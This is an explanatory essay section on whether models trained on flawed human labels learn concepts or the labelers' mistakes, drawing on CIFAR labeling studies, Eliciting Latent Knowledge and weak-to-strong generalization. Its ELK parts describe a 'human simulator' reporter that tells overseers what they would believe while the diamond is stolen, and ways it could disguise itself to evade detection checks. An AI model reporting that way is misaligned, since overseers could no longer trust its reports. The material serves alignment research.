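How often this happens in practice depends on what human errors are like. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay about the dangers of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky stated as fact, without data, that "[h]uman raters make systematic errors – regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." He inferred that a program that learns faithfully from human feedback will learn an inaccurate description of human preferences, and that the best predictor of people's answers will also predict their errors.

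*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) assumes nearly the opposite. Its statistical method requires labelers' mistakes to be independent of one another and of a text's content. The paper defends this by arguing that when the instructions let people classify texts almost mechanically, most errors come from inattention. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) predicts that paid online labelers will make both random slips and mistakes on cases that people find hard, and suggests that the slips are probably easier to fix.

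In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. These are color photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, dog, truck and ship. Three workers labeled each image, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if it differed from the official one. About 18% of individual labels were wrong. The majority vote was wrong for 9.03% of the images, and at least one of the three labels was wrong for 40.21%.

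If the three workers had erred independently, at least two would have been wrong about 8.3% of the images, so a majority vote could not have had a higher error rate than that. The actual rate was 9.03%, so errors clustered on the same images. The published figures also imply that all three workers chose the same wrong class for about 240 images. Independent errors spread evenly over the nine other classes would produce only three or four.

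Workers usually confused classes that look alike. They confused trucks with automobiles about 25 to 30% of the time, far more often than other pairs. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the errors depended on anything besides the true class. They sorted the images in each class into five groups by visual similarity, as measured by a neural network, and compared the mistakes in each group with artificial errors that had the same class-by-class rates. The human errors varied from group to group much more than the artificial ones, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻³⁶. So which trucks people mislabel depends partly on how the trucks look. The tiny *p*-value is strong evidence of this dependence, but it doesn't measure how long a description of it would be.

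These classes were about as clear as possible, so the workers' errors are some evidence that mistakes can follow a pattern even when the instructions are clear. The evidence is weaker for texts, because a blurred picture can mislead someone who understands the instructions perfectly. The labeler in version B is also misled despite understanding the instructions.

Most of these errors would not change a rule that gives each class a single label. Workers usually labeled trucks correctly, so a clause that turned every truck into an automobile would create more exceptions than it removed. A useful clause would have to pick out the kinds of truck that most people get wrong. But a blanket clause would work for some classes in a second set, CIFAR-100. Wei and colleagues had one worker label each image with one of 100 classes, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars,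 the most common label was wrong. Naming two classes out of 100 takes about 14 bits, so a clause that reassigns all the shrews to the class workers chose most often would quickly shorten the message, and those labels would no longer count as mistakes, as with the dusk raccoons.

However, a label that differs from the official one isn't always a mistake. Some CIFAR-100 pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Both labels are true of the picture, so a rule that learned to answer "man" would have learned what workers tend to pay attention to, and it would be odd to call that a mistake about the concept "man".

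Even so, with a collection this large, the simplest fit can include quite complicated patterns of mistakes. One worker's labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contain about 8,800 errors. Adding one more error to a list that long takes about 5.4 bits, 2.2 to help identify the image and 3.2 to name the wrong class. A 400-bit clause would therefore shorten the message if it accounted for about 75 more errors than it introduced, which is less than 1% of the total.

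Errors in sentence labels follow a different kind of pattern. Chew and colleagues reanalyzed the 500 sentence pairs that four people had labeled and found that departures from the consensus label varied with the pair, the labeler and the round of labeling. The pair mattered most, and one that was a standard deviation harder than average had about twice the odds of an error. But the researchers could hardly predict errors from measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and the number of shared words or names. The only feature that clearly helped was a negation in one sentence of the pair but not the other. It raised the odds of an error by about a fifth, and the effect disappeared when the model included a measure of ambiguity.

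Ambiguity predicted the errors well, but it was measured from the labels themselves, so a rule for labeling new sentences can't use it. The features covered only the surface of the text, so a longer description based on meaning might still predict the errors. When Chew and colleagues instead counted as errors the labels that people later rejected, error rates varied almost entirely between labelers and hardly at all between sentence pairs. If we know who is careless, we can judge how many of that person's labels to distrust, but not which ones.

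People who check labels can also err in one direction. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a volunteer judged whether the labels on images from standard test sets were right. On control images with known answers, the volunteer accepted 29% of the wrong labels and rejected none of the correct ones. Dividing the share of labels the volunteer rejected by 0.71 corrects for this, so a rejection rate of 10% implies that about 14% are wrong. The error is regular, and its rate takes only a few bits to state. But only one person did the checking, and the rate doesn't identify which wrong labels got through.

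The evidence supports some parts of Yudkowsky's claim better than others. The CIFAR workers' errors favored particular classes and depended on how the images looked, which supports "regular" and, to a lesser extent, "predictable". The support for "compactly describable" is weaker. The failure of the text features counts against it for sentences, and none of these studies measured how many bits it would take to describe the errors. Yudkowsky's raters would also be judging the behavior of AI systems, a very different task from identifying trucks in tiny photographs. But his conclusion about the best predictor doesn't require every error to have a short description. The raccoon clause entered the rule even when half the labeler's mistakes were random, and with 50,000 labels a clause can be 400 bits long and still be compact enough to be worth including.

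## When is predicting the labeler simpler than applying the concept?

The clause "or a raccoon in poor light" is part of the rule for one word. A labeler who sees badly at dusk will probably make similar mistakes with other words, such as calling a fox a dog or a hare a rabbit. To reproduce this person's labels for many words, we could add a separate clause to each word's rule, or describe the labeler's eyesight once and use that description for every word.

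A *labeler model* is a predictor that works out what the labeler would say. Given a picture of an animal, it computes how the animal would look to the labeler in that lighting, and returns the word the labeler would use for something that looks that way.

### Spreading the cost over many words

Suppose a labeler model takes 600 bits, and that it replaces a 40-bit clause in the rule for each word.

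| Number of words | Separate clauses, in bits | One labeler model, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 600 |
| 15 | 600 | 600 |
| 16 | 640 | 600 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 600 |

The labeler model is shorter from the sixteenth word on. If connecting each word to the model takes another 10 bits, the saving falls from 40 bits per word to 30, and the labeler model is shorter from the twenty-first. A real person's eyesight, habits and lapses would take far more than 600 bits to describe, but people also know many words. At a saving of 40 bits per word, a model of 60,000 bits would be worth including from the 1,501st word.

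A labeler model can also account for mistakes that are too rare to justify a clause of their own. If one word has four dusk errors among 1,000 labels, they stay on its exception list. But if 18 words have four such errors each, the 18 lists take about 635 bits, so a 600-bit labeler model that predicts all 72 errors is shorter.

The labeler model also extends mistakes to words with no recorded mistakes. If every badger in the collection appears in daylight, a rule learned only from the "badger" labels might well be right about badgers at dusk, but the labeler model would predict this labeler's mistakes about them.

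Some systems already contain a model of people because they learned to predict human behavior or writing for other reasons. To predict the labels, such a system needs only a *pointer*, a short instruction to look up what it predicts this person would answer, rather than another 600 bits. If the pointer takes 20 bits and the raccoon clause takes 40, using the labeler model is shorter even for a single word.

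### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, a researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described the general form of this worry in 2021. Later that year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu developed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond.

The vault has a camera and too many locks, alarms and other devices for a person to operate. A program called the *predictor* takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and judge which look good, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video they would like best. But some actions lead to a good video even though the diamond is missing. For example, the system might leave a convincing fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera.

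To predict that a camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by adding a second program, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues hope it will also answer truthfully in cases where people don't know.

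In the terms of the cat example, "the diamond is in the room" is a category, each predicted video is a case, and a person's answer is a label. The labeler means to track where the diamond is but has to judge by the video. Two kinds of reporter could come out of the training:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the translator looks through the points for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
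- The *human simulator* takes only the predicted video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. It is a labeler model.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | The person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

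If the training cases come only from the first two rows, both reporters fit the labels perfectly. If even a few come from the third, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the person's mistake. Christiano and colleagues concede that, since the labels come from people, the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels."

Training can therefore produce a labeler model in two ways. Wrong labels favor it because it fits them. With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which reporter is simpler under the training method or easier for it to reach. Christiano and colleagues focus on perfect labels because they think that case is more likely to contain the fundamental difficulty.

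### Which reporter is shorter when every label is right?

At first sight, the direct translator looks shorter than the human simulator. It needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state, whereas the simulator needs a full account of how people reason from what they see. If we only want to ask about diamonds, the translator can leave out every other concept, but the simulator still needs most of that account.

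But the translator's length depends on how much the predictor's way of representing the world differs from ours, while the human simulator's length depends on people, who stay the same as the predictor becomes more elaborate. Christiano and colleagues imagine predictors that represent a room as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then as atoms, and finally as physical fields. A rule for counting the people in the room may get longer at each step, and could eventually become longer than a description of how a person would count them.

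They work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people see only how many cells are on in each large block of the grid, and they explain the changing counts by supposing that objects exist, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so it grows in proportion to the objects' size. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, and "moves diagonally" is as short for an object of a million cells as for one of five. For large enough objects, the human simulator is therefore shorter. This assumes that the large patterns have no short description, since a regular pattern of even a million cells takes few bits to describe.

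In these examples the reporter contains its own model of human reasoning. If it can reuse the predictor's model instead, the human simulator is shorter still. However, a predictor that models people also contains information about what their words mean, which the direct translator might reuse. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of joint work with Christiano, considers it very plausible that this would make up the difference, but describes two ways it could fail. The predictor might model people neuron by neuron, which would leave no easy way to read off what "diamond" means. Or it might contain a usable model of how people match words to things, including their errors. The simplest translator would then copy those errors and give the same answers as the human simulator.

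Even if the direct translator is shorter, a few wrong labels can cancel its advantage. Suppose it is 1,000 bits shorter than the human simulator and there are a million labels. If the human simulator predicts all the labeler's mistakes, the direct translator needs a list of them as exceptions. Listing 65 mistakes takes about 993 bits and listing 66 takes about 1,007, so the human simulator becomes shorter overall at about one predictable mistake per 15,000 labels. Even the majority votes on the CIFAR-10 photographs differed from the official labels far more often than that.

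### Penalizing length, time and other traits

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of proposals for favoring the direct translator. They want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they look for a possible situation in which each proposal fails, and drop the proposal if they can describe one. Such a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method may still work most of the time.

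Penalizing complexity, as minimum description length (MDL) does, fails when the predictor's representation is so different from ours that a program translating it into our concepts is longer than one predicting the labeler.

Another proposal is to penalize computation time, which description length ignores. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator only has to look up the result, while the human simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion. The translator's advantage could grow with the predictor, because it would have more computation to reuse. But human reasoning about the training cases may be easy to simulate. The simulation would then take a fixed amount of time, and looking up the answer in a predictor with ten trillion variables could take longer. Harder training cases would help only if the translator could solve them and the simulator couldn't,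 and neither could solve some hard cases, such as reading an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this proposal much more promising than penalizing complexity, and could not rule out that some clever choice of training cases would make it work.

The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it predicts the video, so a reporter that relies on the video looks suspicious. We could therefore also penalize a reporter for waiting until late in the calculation. This penalty fails if a careful thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond safe forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to think so can then answer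 earlier than an honest one.

We could also penalize the human simulator for working with any predictor that makes videos, which it does because it needs only the video. A direct translator works with one particular predictor and gives gibberish with any other. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by comparing the predictor with a stored description and giving nonsense answers unless they match. The description would be short if the predictor followed a few simple laws, even if it applied them to a huge number of atoms.

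Finally, people could compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two situations are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there is probably a human simulator. A dishonest reporter might need so much computation to pass such checks that answering honestly would be easier. The counterexample is a reporter that computes which set of answers would look consistent to a person. The difficulty of this depends mainly on how people check, so it need not grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from watertight, and think some consistency check may favor the translator.

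### Letting the honest answer pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a way to recover the bits that an honest translation takes. His idea was that describing what words mean also partly describes the people who use them correctly. Once we have written down what "diamond" means and know that people answer certain questions about diamonds correctly, we don't need to describe separately how they answer those questions.

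Suppose, for illustration, that a description of people takes 50,000 bits, an honest translation takes 10,000, and a pointer to what people would answer takes 1,000. The rest of the world model takes the same number of bits in every case, so we can leave it out.

| What we write down | People | Ways of answering | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pointer to people's answers | 50,000 | 1,000 | 51,000 |
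| Only the honest translation | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Both, with a requirement that they agree | 40,000 | 11,000 | 51,000 |

In the last row, we write down both ways of answering first, then add a description of people, accepting only descriptions for which the two ways agree on the training questions. If only one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions passes this test, it narrows the choice as much as 10,000 bits of description would, so we need only 40,000 more. This saving offsets the bits used to specify the honest translation, but the result is at best a tie.

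*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* tests this proposal by looking for rival programs that would score better. The most damaging rival uses the free requirement to make the world model predict one half of every training input from the other half, rather than to make the two ways of answering agree. This determines most of the description of the world, probably including how people use language. Requiring agreement as well then saves few further bits, fewer than it takes to specify the honest translation.

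The obvious repair is to drop the training data from the requirement and make the two ways of answering agree on every possible question that people would understand. But a new rival can then describe people who understand nothing, so the requirement never applies and offsets none of the bits needed to specify the honest translation. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the repaired version. A related trick is to describe people who behave normally but rule out certain complicated events, such as someone living for a million years, which saves the bits needed to describe how people would behave if those events happened.

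The post offers only partial fixes. One is to specify, without referring to people, a set of basic factual questions that people always answer correctly, which the post suggests should not be very difficult. The proposal also requires training procedures unlike those in ordinary use. Still, the failures come from specific ways a program can exploit the requirement, and they don't refute the underlying idea that meanings and speakers share information.

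### Better labels

Since the proposal only produced a tie, Christiano added a step to favor the honest translation. The step uses a quick labeling procedure and a careful one, and deliberately includes some cases where the careful procedure corrects the quick labels. A model of the quick labeler doesn't fit these cases. In version B of the cat example, a zoologist could relabel some of the dusk raccoons, so the rule with the raccoon clause would no longer match every label.

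A program could still model the careful procedure. Christiano's answer was to make that procedure complicated, for example by giving the careful labelers other AI systems as assistants, so that a model of it takes more bits. In the table above, if pointing to the careful answers took 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, predicting them would take 52,000 bits in total. The honest translation paired with a model of the quick labeler would take 51,000 and would also fit every label. But 66 predictable mistakes in a million labels could cancel that 1,000-bit advantage, so the careful procedure would need to be almost perfect. The calculation also assumes that the honest translation saves at least as many bits as it takes to describe.

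A careful labeling procedure for the vault might have one person operate the devices and try to fool a second person who watches the video. The operator labels the case because they know what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer would get this case wrong. The counterexample to this procedure is a reporter that reasons with human concepts but more thoroughly than any person, so it checks all 100 flaws. It matches the operator's labels and fails only on attacks that use physics no human understands.

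AI assistants could help the labelers understand more, but they might not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned without needing far more training than the predictor did. People might instead try to adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to our category "diamond".

Another remedy is to show people pairs of answers and penalize one only if they are sure it is worse than the other, instead of rewarding a program for matching each human answer. For an animal in bad light, the labeler might decline to choose between "cat" and "not cat", and the dusk raccoons would then provide no evidence for the clause. This should remove many mistakes made in doubt, but not confident ones, such as mistaking a good fake for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues suggest training another AI system to point out how a person's judgment might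 be wrong, so that people are confident less often and with better reason. They also suggest finding the few labels that push a program toward the human simulator, and either checking them more carefully or leaving them out.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats errors in the labels as the more tractable part of the problem. If a training method favored the direct translator when all the labels were right, it would also tolerate a small rate of mistakes, and the report says there are many ways to reduce that rate. As a rough guide, a reporter that learned from only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Yudkowsky, who argued that the best predictor of people's answers will also predict their errors, is more pessimistic. The report summarizes his view as being that the problem may be manageable with current methods but will return with sufficiently powerful systems.

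Even with the errors removed, the choice between a human simulator and an honest reporter still depends on which is simpler. Like the reporter, the simulator never gives an answer that its labelers are sure is worse, so both get a perfect score on clear-cut comparisons.

### The prize proposals of 2022

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 submissions, of which 32 won $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win if it overcame the counterexamples published so far, and the Center then described new situations in which the proposal would fail.

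Several proposals exploit the fact that the human simulator discards information. If two situations produce the same video and the diamond is missing in only one, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, so we might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a human simulator could add variety by choosing at random among the situations that a person would consider possible. We could instead require the answers to be useful to a second AI system, such as one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could encode information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

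Other proposals try to detect the human simulator by its structure. If it contains a model of people, it should be easy to convert into a predictor of other human behavior, so we could penalize any reporter that converts easily. The counterexample is a scrambled human simulator, which still works but is too tangled to convert into anything else. If the original simulator is much shorter than the direct translator, the scrambled version may be shorter too. Penalizing reporters that read many parts of the predictor's state fails for much the same reason as penalizing late ones did, because predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer facts than determining what is true.

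We might also penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, and nobody can see it happen. At that point the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", though the real situation has hardly changed. The Center replied that the predictor's state may itself be discontinuous. If it consists of sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it represents, so an honest reporter's answer would have to jump too.

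The proposal closest to how people actually build these systems is to train a series of reporters. We would start with a predictor simple enough that direct translation is shorter than human simulation, then improve the predictor in small steps, adjusting the reporter each time. A small adjustment to an honest reporter should take fewer bits than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because that is the smaller change. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, quite different way of representing the world and relies on it more and more. Translating the new representation takes many bits from the start, however little the predictor uses it, and adding a human simulator for that part alone could take fewer. The resulting reporter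 would be honest about some things and repeat human beliefs about others.

Some entrants proposed training on a series of better and better human judges, hoping the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead extrapolate only to a judge more careful than any in the training set, who could still be fooled. If predicting that judge takes fewer bits than translating, nothing in the training would favor the translator.

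Almost every counterexample assumes that the human simulator is much shorter and faster than the direct translator, so it can include extra code for scrambling, hiding information or checking the predictor and still be shorter. If the two are close in length, this extra code could make the human simulator longer, and several of the proposals might work. Christiano and colleagues were also fairly hopeful, and Christiano himself put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

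### Is the concept itself cheap to point to?

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) starts from the same observation, that a good predictor of the world has to model people, but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Human values affect what people do, so any model that predicts the world well enough must represent those values somewhere, whatever form the model takes. On this view, the hard part is pointing to the values within the model rather than learning them.

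The same argument applies to ordinary categories. A system that predicts which animals climb trees, chase mice and purr will probably represent cats as a category, even without any labels. The labels then only have to indicate which existing category "cat" refers to. Wentworth calls categories that a wide range of learners would arrive at *natural abstractions*. If "cat" is one, a 20-bit pointer to it might replace the 100-bit rule.

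*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* takes a similar position, and expects "what this agent values" to appear as a concept in any system that models another agent. It also acknowledges that people may be too incoherent and confused to have such definite values, in which case an indirect pointer might have to suffice. This worry applies less to cats and diamonds, because there is a fact about where a diamond is even if its owners are confused about what they want.

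If pointing to the concept takes few bits, one argument for the human simulator fails, namely that translating might take a great many. But a system that models the world well enough to contain the concept *cat* also contains the labeler, so the pointer to the labeler's answers is short too. Suppose pointing to cats takes 20 bits and pointing to what this labeler would say takes 30. With 1,000 correct labels, the concept is 10 bits shorter. If the labeler mistook one raccoon for a cat at dusk, listing that exception takes almost exactly 10 bits, which cancels the advantage. Listing two such exceptions takes about 19 bits, so the concept needs 39 bits in total and the labeler still needs 30.

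The calculation depends on how many more bits it takes to point to the labeler than to the animal. Picking out one person among billions, on one occasion, in front of one screen, might take a long description, and the category *cat* requires none of it. If the pointer to the labeler took 220 bits, the concept would still be shorter with 1,000 labels and 30 dusk raccoons, at 211 bits. With 10,000 labels and 300 raccoons, the concept would take about 1,960 bits, and the labeler model would be shorter. If the labeler never makes a mistake that the system could predict, the labeler model stays longer than the concept however many labels we collect.

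## Do trained models learn the concept or the mistakes?

Nobody has counted the bits a real network needs to pick out a concept or the person who labeled it. But researchers can train a network on labels they know to be flawed and compare its answers on new cases with the correct ones. In version B of the cat example, this would mean showing the trained network a new raccoon at dusk.

### Recognizing the writer

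*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), an early study of this sort, examined writers' habits rather than wrong labels. It used three datasets that paid online workers had written to test language understanding. The researchers trained BERT, one of the best language models of the time, with and without an identifier on each example for the worker who wrote it. The identifier raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could have been chance.

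BERT could often identify who wrote an example without being given the writer's ID. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT recognized that worker's questions with a score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by workers who were not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, holding back five of the less prolific workers lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points compared with holding back the same number of questions at random. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. The held-back questions might have been harder, so the team moved between a tenth and three tenths of one prolific worker's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT had lacked examples of that worker's writing. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has 400,000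 examples by 380 people.

BERT therefore learned partly about the writers, and testing it on more questions from the same people would have hidden this. But the study doesn't show that BERT learned wrong answers.

### A weak model as the labeler

To tell whether a trained model has learned the concept or the mistakes, researchers need a labeler whose mistakes they can check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the computation used to pretrain them varied by seven orders of magnitude.

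The main measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

For example, the small model might be right 60% of the time, and the large model might reach 90% if trained on correct labels. A large model that reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels has then recovered half the gap, while one that copied the small model exactly would recover none of it.

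On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest labelers but could exceed 40% when the labeler was closer in size to the model it trained. When the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer, the share was only about 10%.

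The larger models, or *students*, outperformed their labelers in nearly every setting, so they weren't simply imitating them. But the students usually agreed with their labelers more often than the labelers were right, which is possible only if they repeated some of the labelers' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and the smallest labeler, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, the student's answers then matched the truth more often than the labels it had learned from. The term slightly hurt performance when the two models were close in size, and no method worked in every setting.

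Larger students also repeated fewer of the labeler's errors than smaller ones did, even though larger models have more capacity to imitate. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models, at least when they have limited data.

The language models' pretraining text probably included similar questions, which could make the right answers unusually easy to bring out. To avoid this, the team used AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, to label photographs for newer networks that had been pretrained on images without category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The best student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own with correct labels. A student can therefore improve on its labeler even if its pretraining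 included no category labels.

### Mistakes that the student can predict

The labels in these experiments contained whatever errors small models happen to make. In further experiments, Burns and colleagues kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed the kind of error.

One experiment used a mid-sized model to turn each science question into a long list of numbers, called *features*. The weak labeler could use only the first few features, while the student could use all of them, so the student was able to reproduce the labeler's mistakes exactly. After training on 13,000 of the labeler's labels, the student was hardly better than the labeler. The researchers then trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to make them as inaccurate as the labeler's. The student was much more accurate than these labels.

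A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of one weak labeler. The student was about as accurate as that labeler was before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones, just as the shortest message did for the labeler who made 30 random slips and also mislabeled 30 raccoons at dusk.

The team saw similar differences when it trained whole language models. When only the longest texts had wrong labels, the student learned the mistake very quickly. When the errors came from a weak model, the student often improved at first and then began to copy them. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

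The most extreme test added a sentence to every question stating the labeler's answer, which made that answer trivial to predict. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence term it fell from about 80% to under 5%. Choosing the rule with the minimum description length would also lead to copying the labeler. "Copy the stated answer" is a very short rule that fits every label, whereas the rule for the correct answer would need an exception list of about 8,800 bits if 3,000 of 10,000 labels were wrong.

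This test matters because a model that has read a great deal of human writing may predict a human labeler's answer almost as easily as if it were written in the question. The students in the main experiments lacked this advantage because their pretraining did not involve imitating small models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may understate the problem of copying for future models trained on human labels.

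### When more training makes the student worse

Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate the labeler perfectly. Similarly, the raccoon clause became more worthwhile with each additional label.

Their experiments showed the start of this process. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy on the ChatGPT task often rose and then began to fall before it had seen every training example once, so the fall can't have come from memorizing repeated examples. The student was learning the labeler's errors as a pattern that carried over to new cases.

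Stopping the student's training at its best point recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end on the ChatGPT task, and about 15 points more on language tasks. Finding that point required correct answers, which would not be available in practice. On language tasks, it recovered about 10 points more than using the weak labels to decide when to stop.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that this rise and fall can happen in a simplified case. A very simple image network labels data for a slightly more complex one, the student, and each example combines signals of varying difficulty with irrelevant noise. When data are abundant, the student corrects its labeler's mistakes early in training, but training for too long can undo the correction. When data are scarce, the student also fits the noise, which is either harmless on new examples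 or ruins its performance, depending on the amount of data. Stopping early is therefore reasonable when there are many labels, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends it, but the problem is different when there are few.

### Which errors a student filters out

A student model can outperform the labeler it learned from. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the existing explanations into three groups: the student can represent more than its labeler, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or training stops before it has learned all the labeler's errors.

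The paper adds an explanation that requires none of these advantages. Suppose the labeler and the student are both linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and the student sees fewer examples than there are features. Many sets of weights then fit the labels perfectly, and the student learns the set with the smallest weights overall. This set keeps only the part of the labeler's weights that affects the labels on those examples. The labeler's weights mix truth and error, so the student loses some of each, and it does better than the labeler if it loses more error than truth.

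*Misfit*, meaning how far the student's predictions differ from the labels it learned from, gives a way to state the gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) starts from an earlier result of this form:

student's error ≤ labeler's error − (misfit − ε)

If the labeler's error is 0.10, the misfit is 0.04 and the leftover term ε is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.07. Disagreeing with the labeler is therefore a good sign if ε is small. Proofs of such results often assume that the student can represent the true rule exactly. The paper finds that ε would vanish if the student matched a particular average over possible labelers, but nobody can generally compute that average. In version B, a student that has learned the raccoon clause matches every label, so its misfit is zero and the inequality guarantees no improvement.

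A less accurate labeler can be better to learn from. Suppose one labeler makes 60 random errors in every 1,000 animals, and another makes 30, all on raccoons at dusk. With enough labels, a student that can recognize raccoons and poor light will learn the concept from the first labeler but copy the second labeler's mistakes on raccoons at dusk. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a general version of this for simplified students. A student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so which labeler is better depends on the student. The paper also shows that when several labelers are combined, choosing their weights from their errors alone, without considering the student, can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice.

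Two other papers address errors that the student can represent. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers weak models that have learned a misleading cue because some groups were rare in their training data. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. This should help if the student is less confident where the labels are wrong. If the student has become certain that raccoons at dusk are cats, retraining will reinforce the mistake.

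*Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the weak model's internal state to estimate which of its labels are correct. It reports that students trained on weak labels still generally perform worse than students trained on correct ones, and cites theoretical work that attributes this partly to systematic mistakes, which students inherit unless the structure of the data makes it possible to correct them.

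### What a model contains when it answers wrongly

A network that repeats a labeler's mistakes may still contain the concept. Burns and colleagues looked for it with probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state. On some of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy. After the model was trained on a weak model's labels, a probe trained on correct labels reached 78%. A model trained entirely on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal state.

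Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, taught models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. They trained eight open language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared with a question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. For instance, when the name is Bob, some models accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and others decide whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words such as "not" and "never".

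The team trained probes on questions with Alice's name and tested them on questions with Bob's. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the score a probe could reach with Alice's answers and the score from following Bob's. It recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

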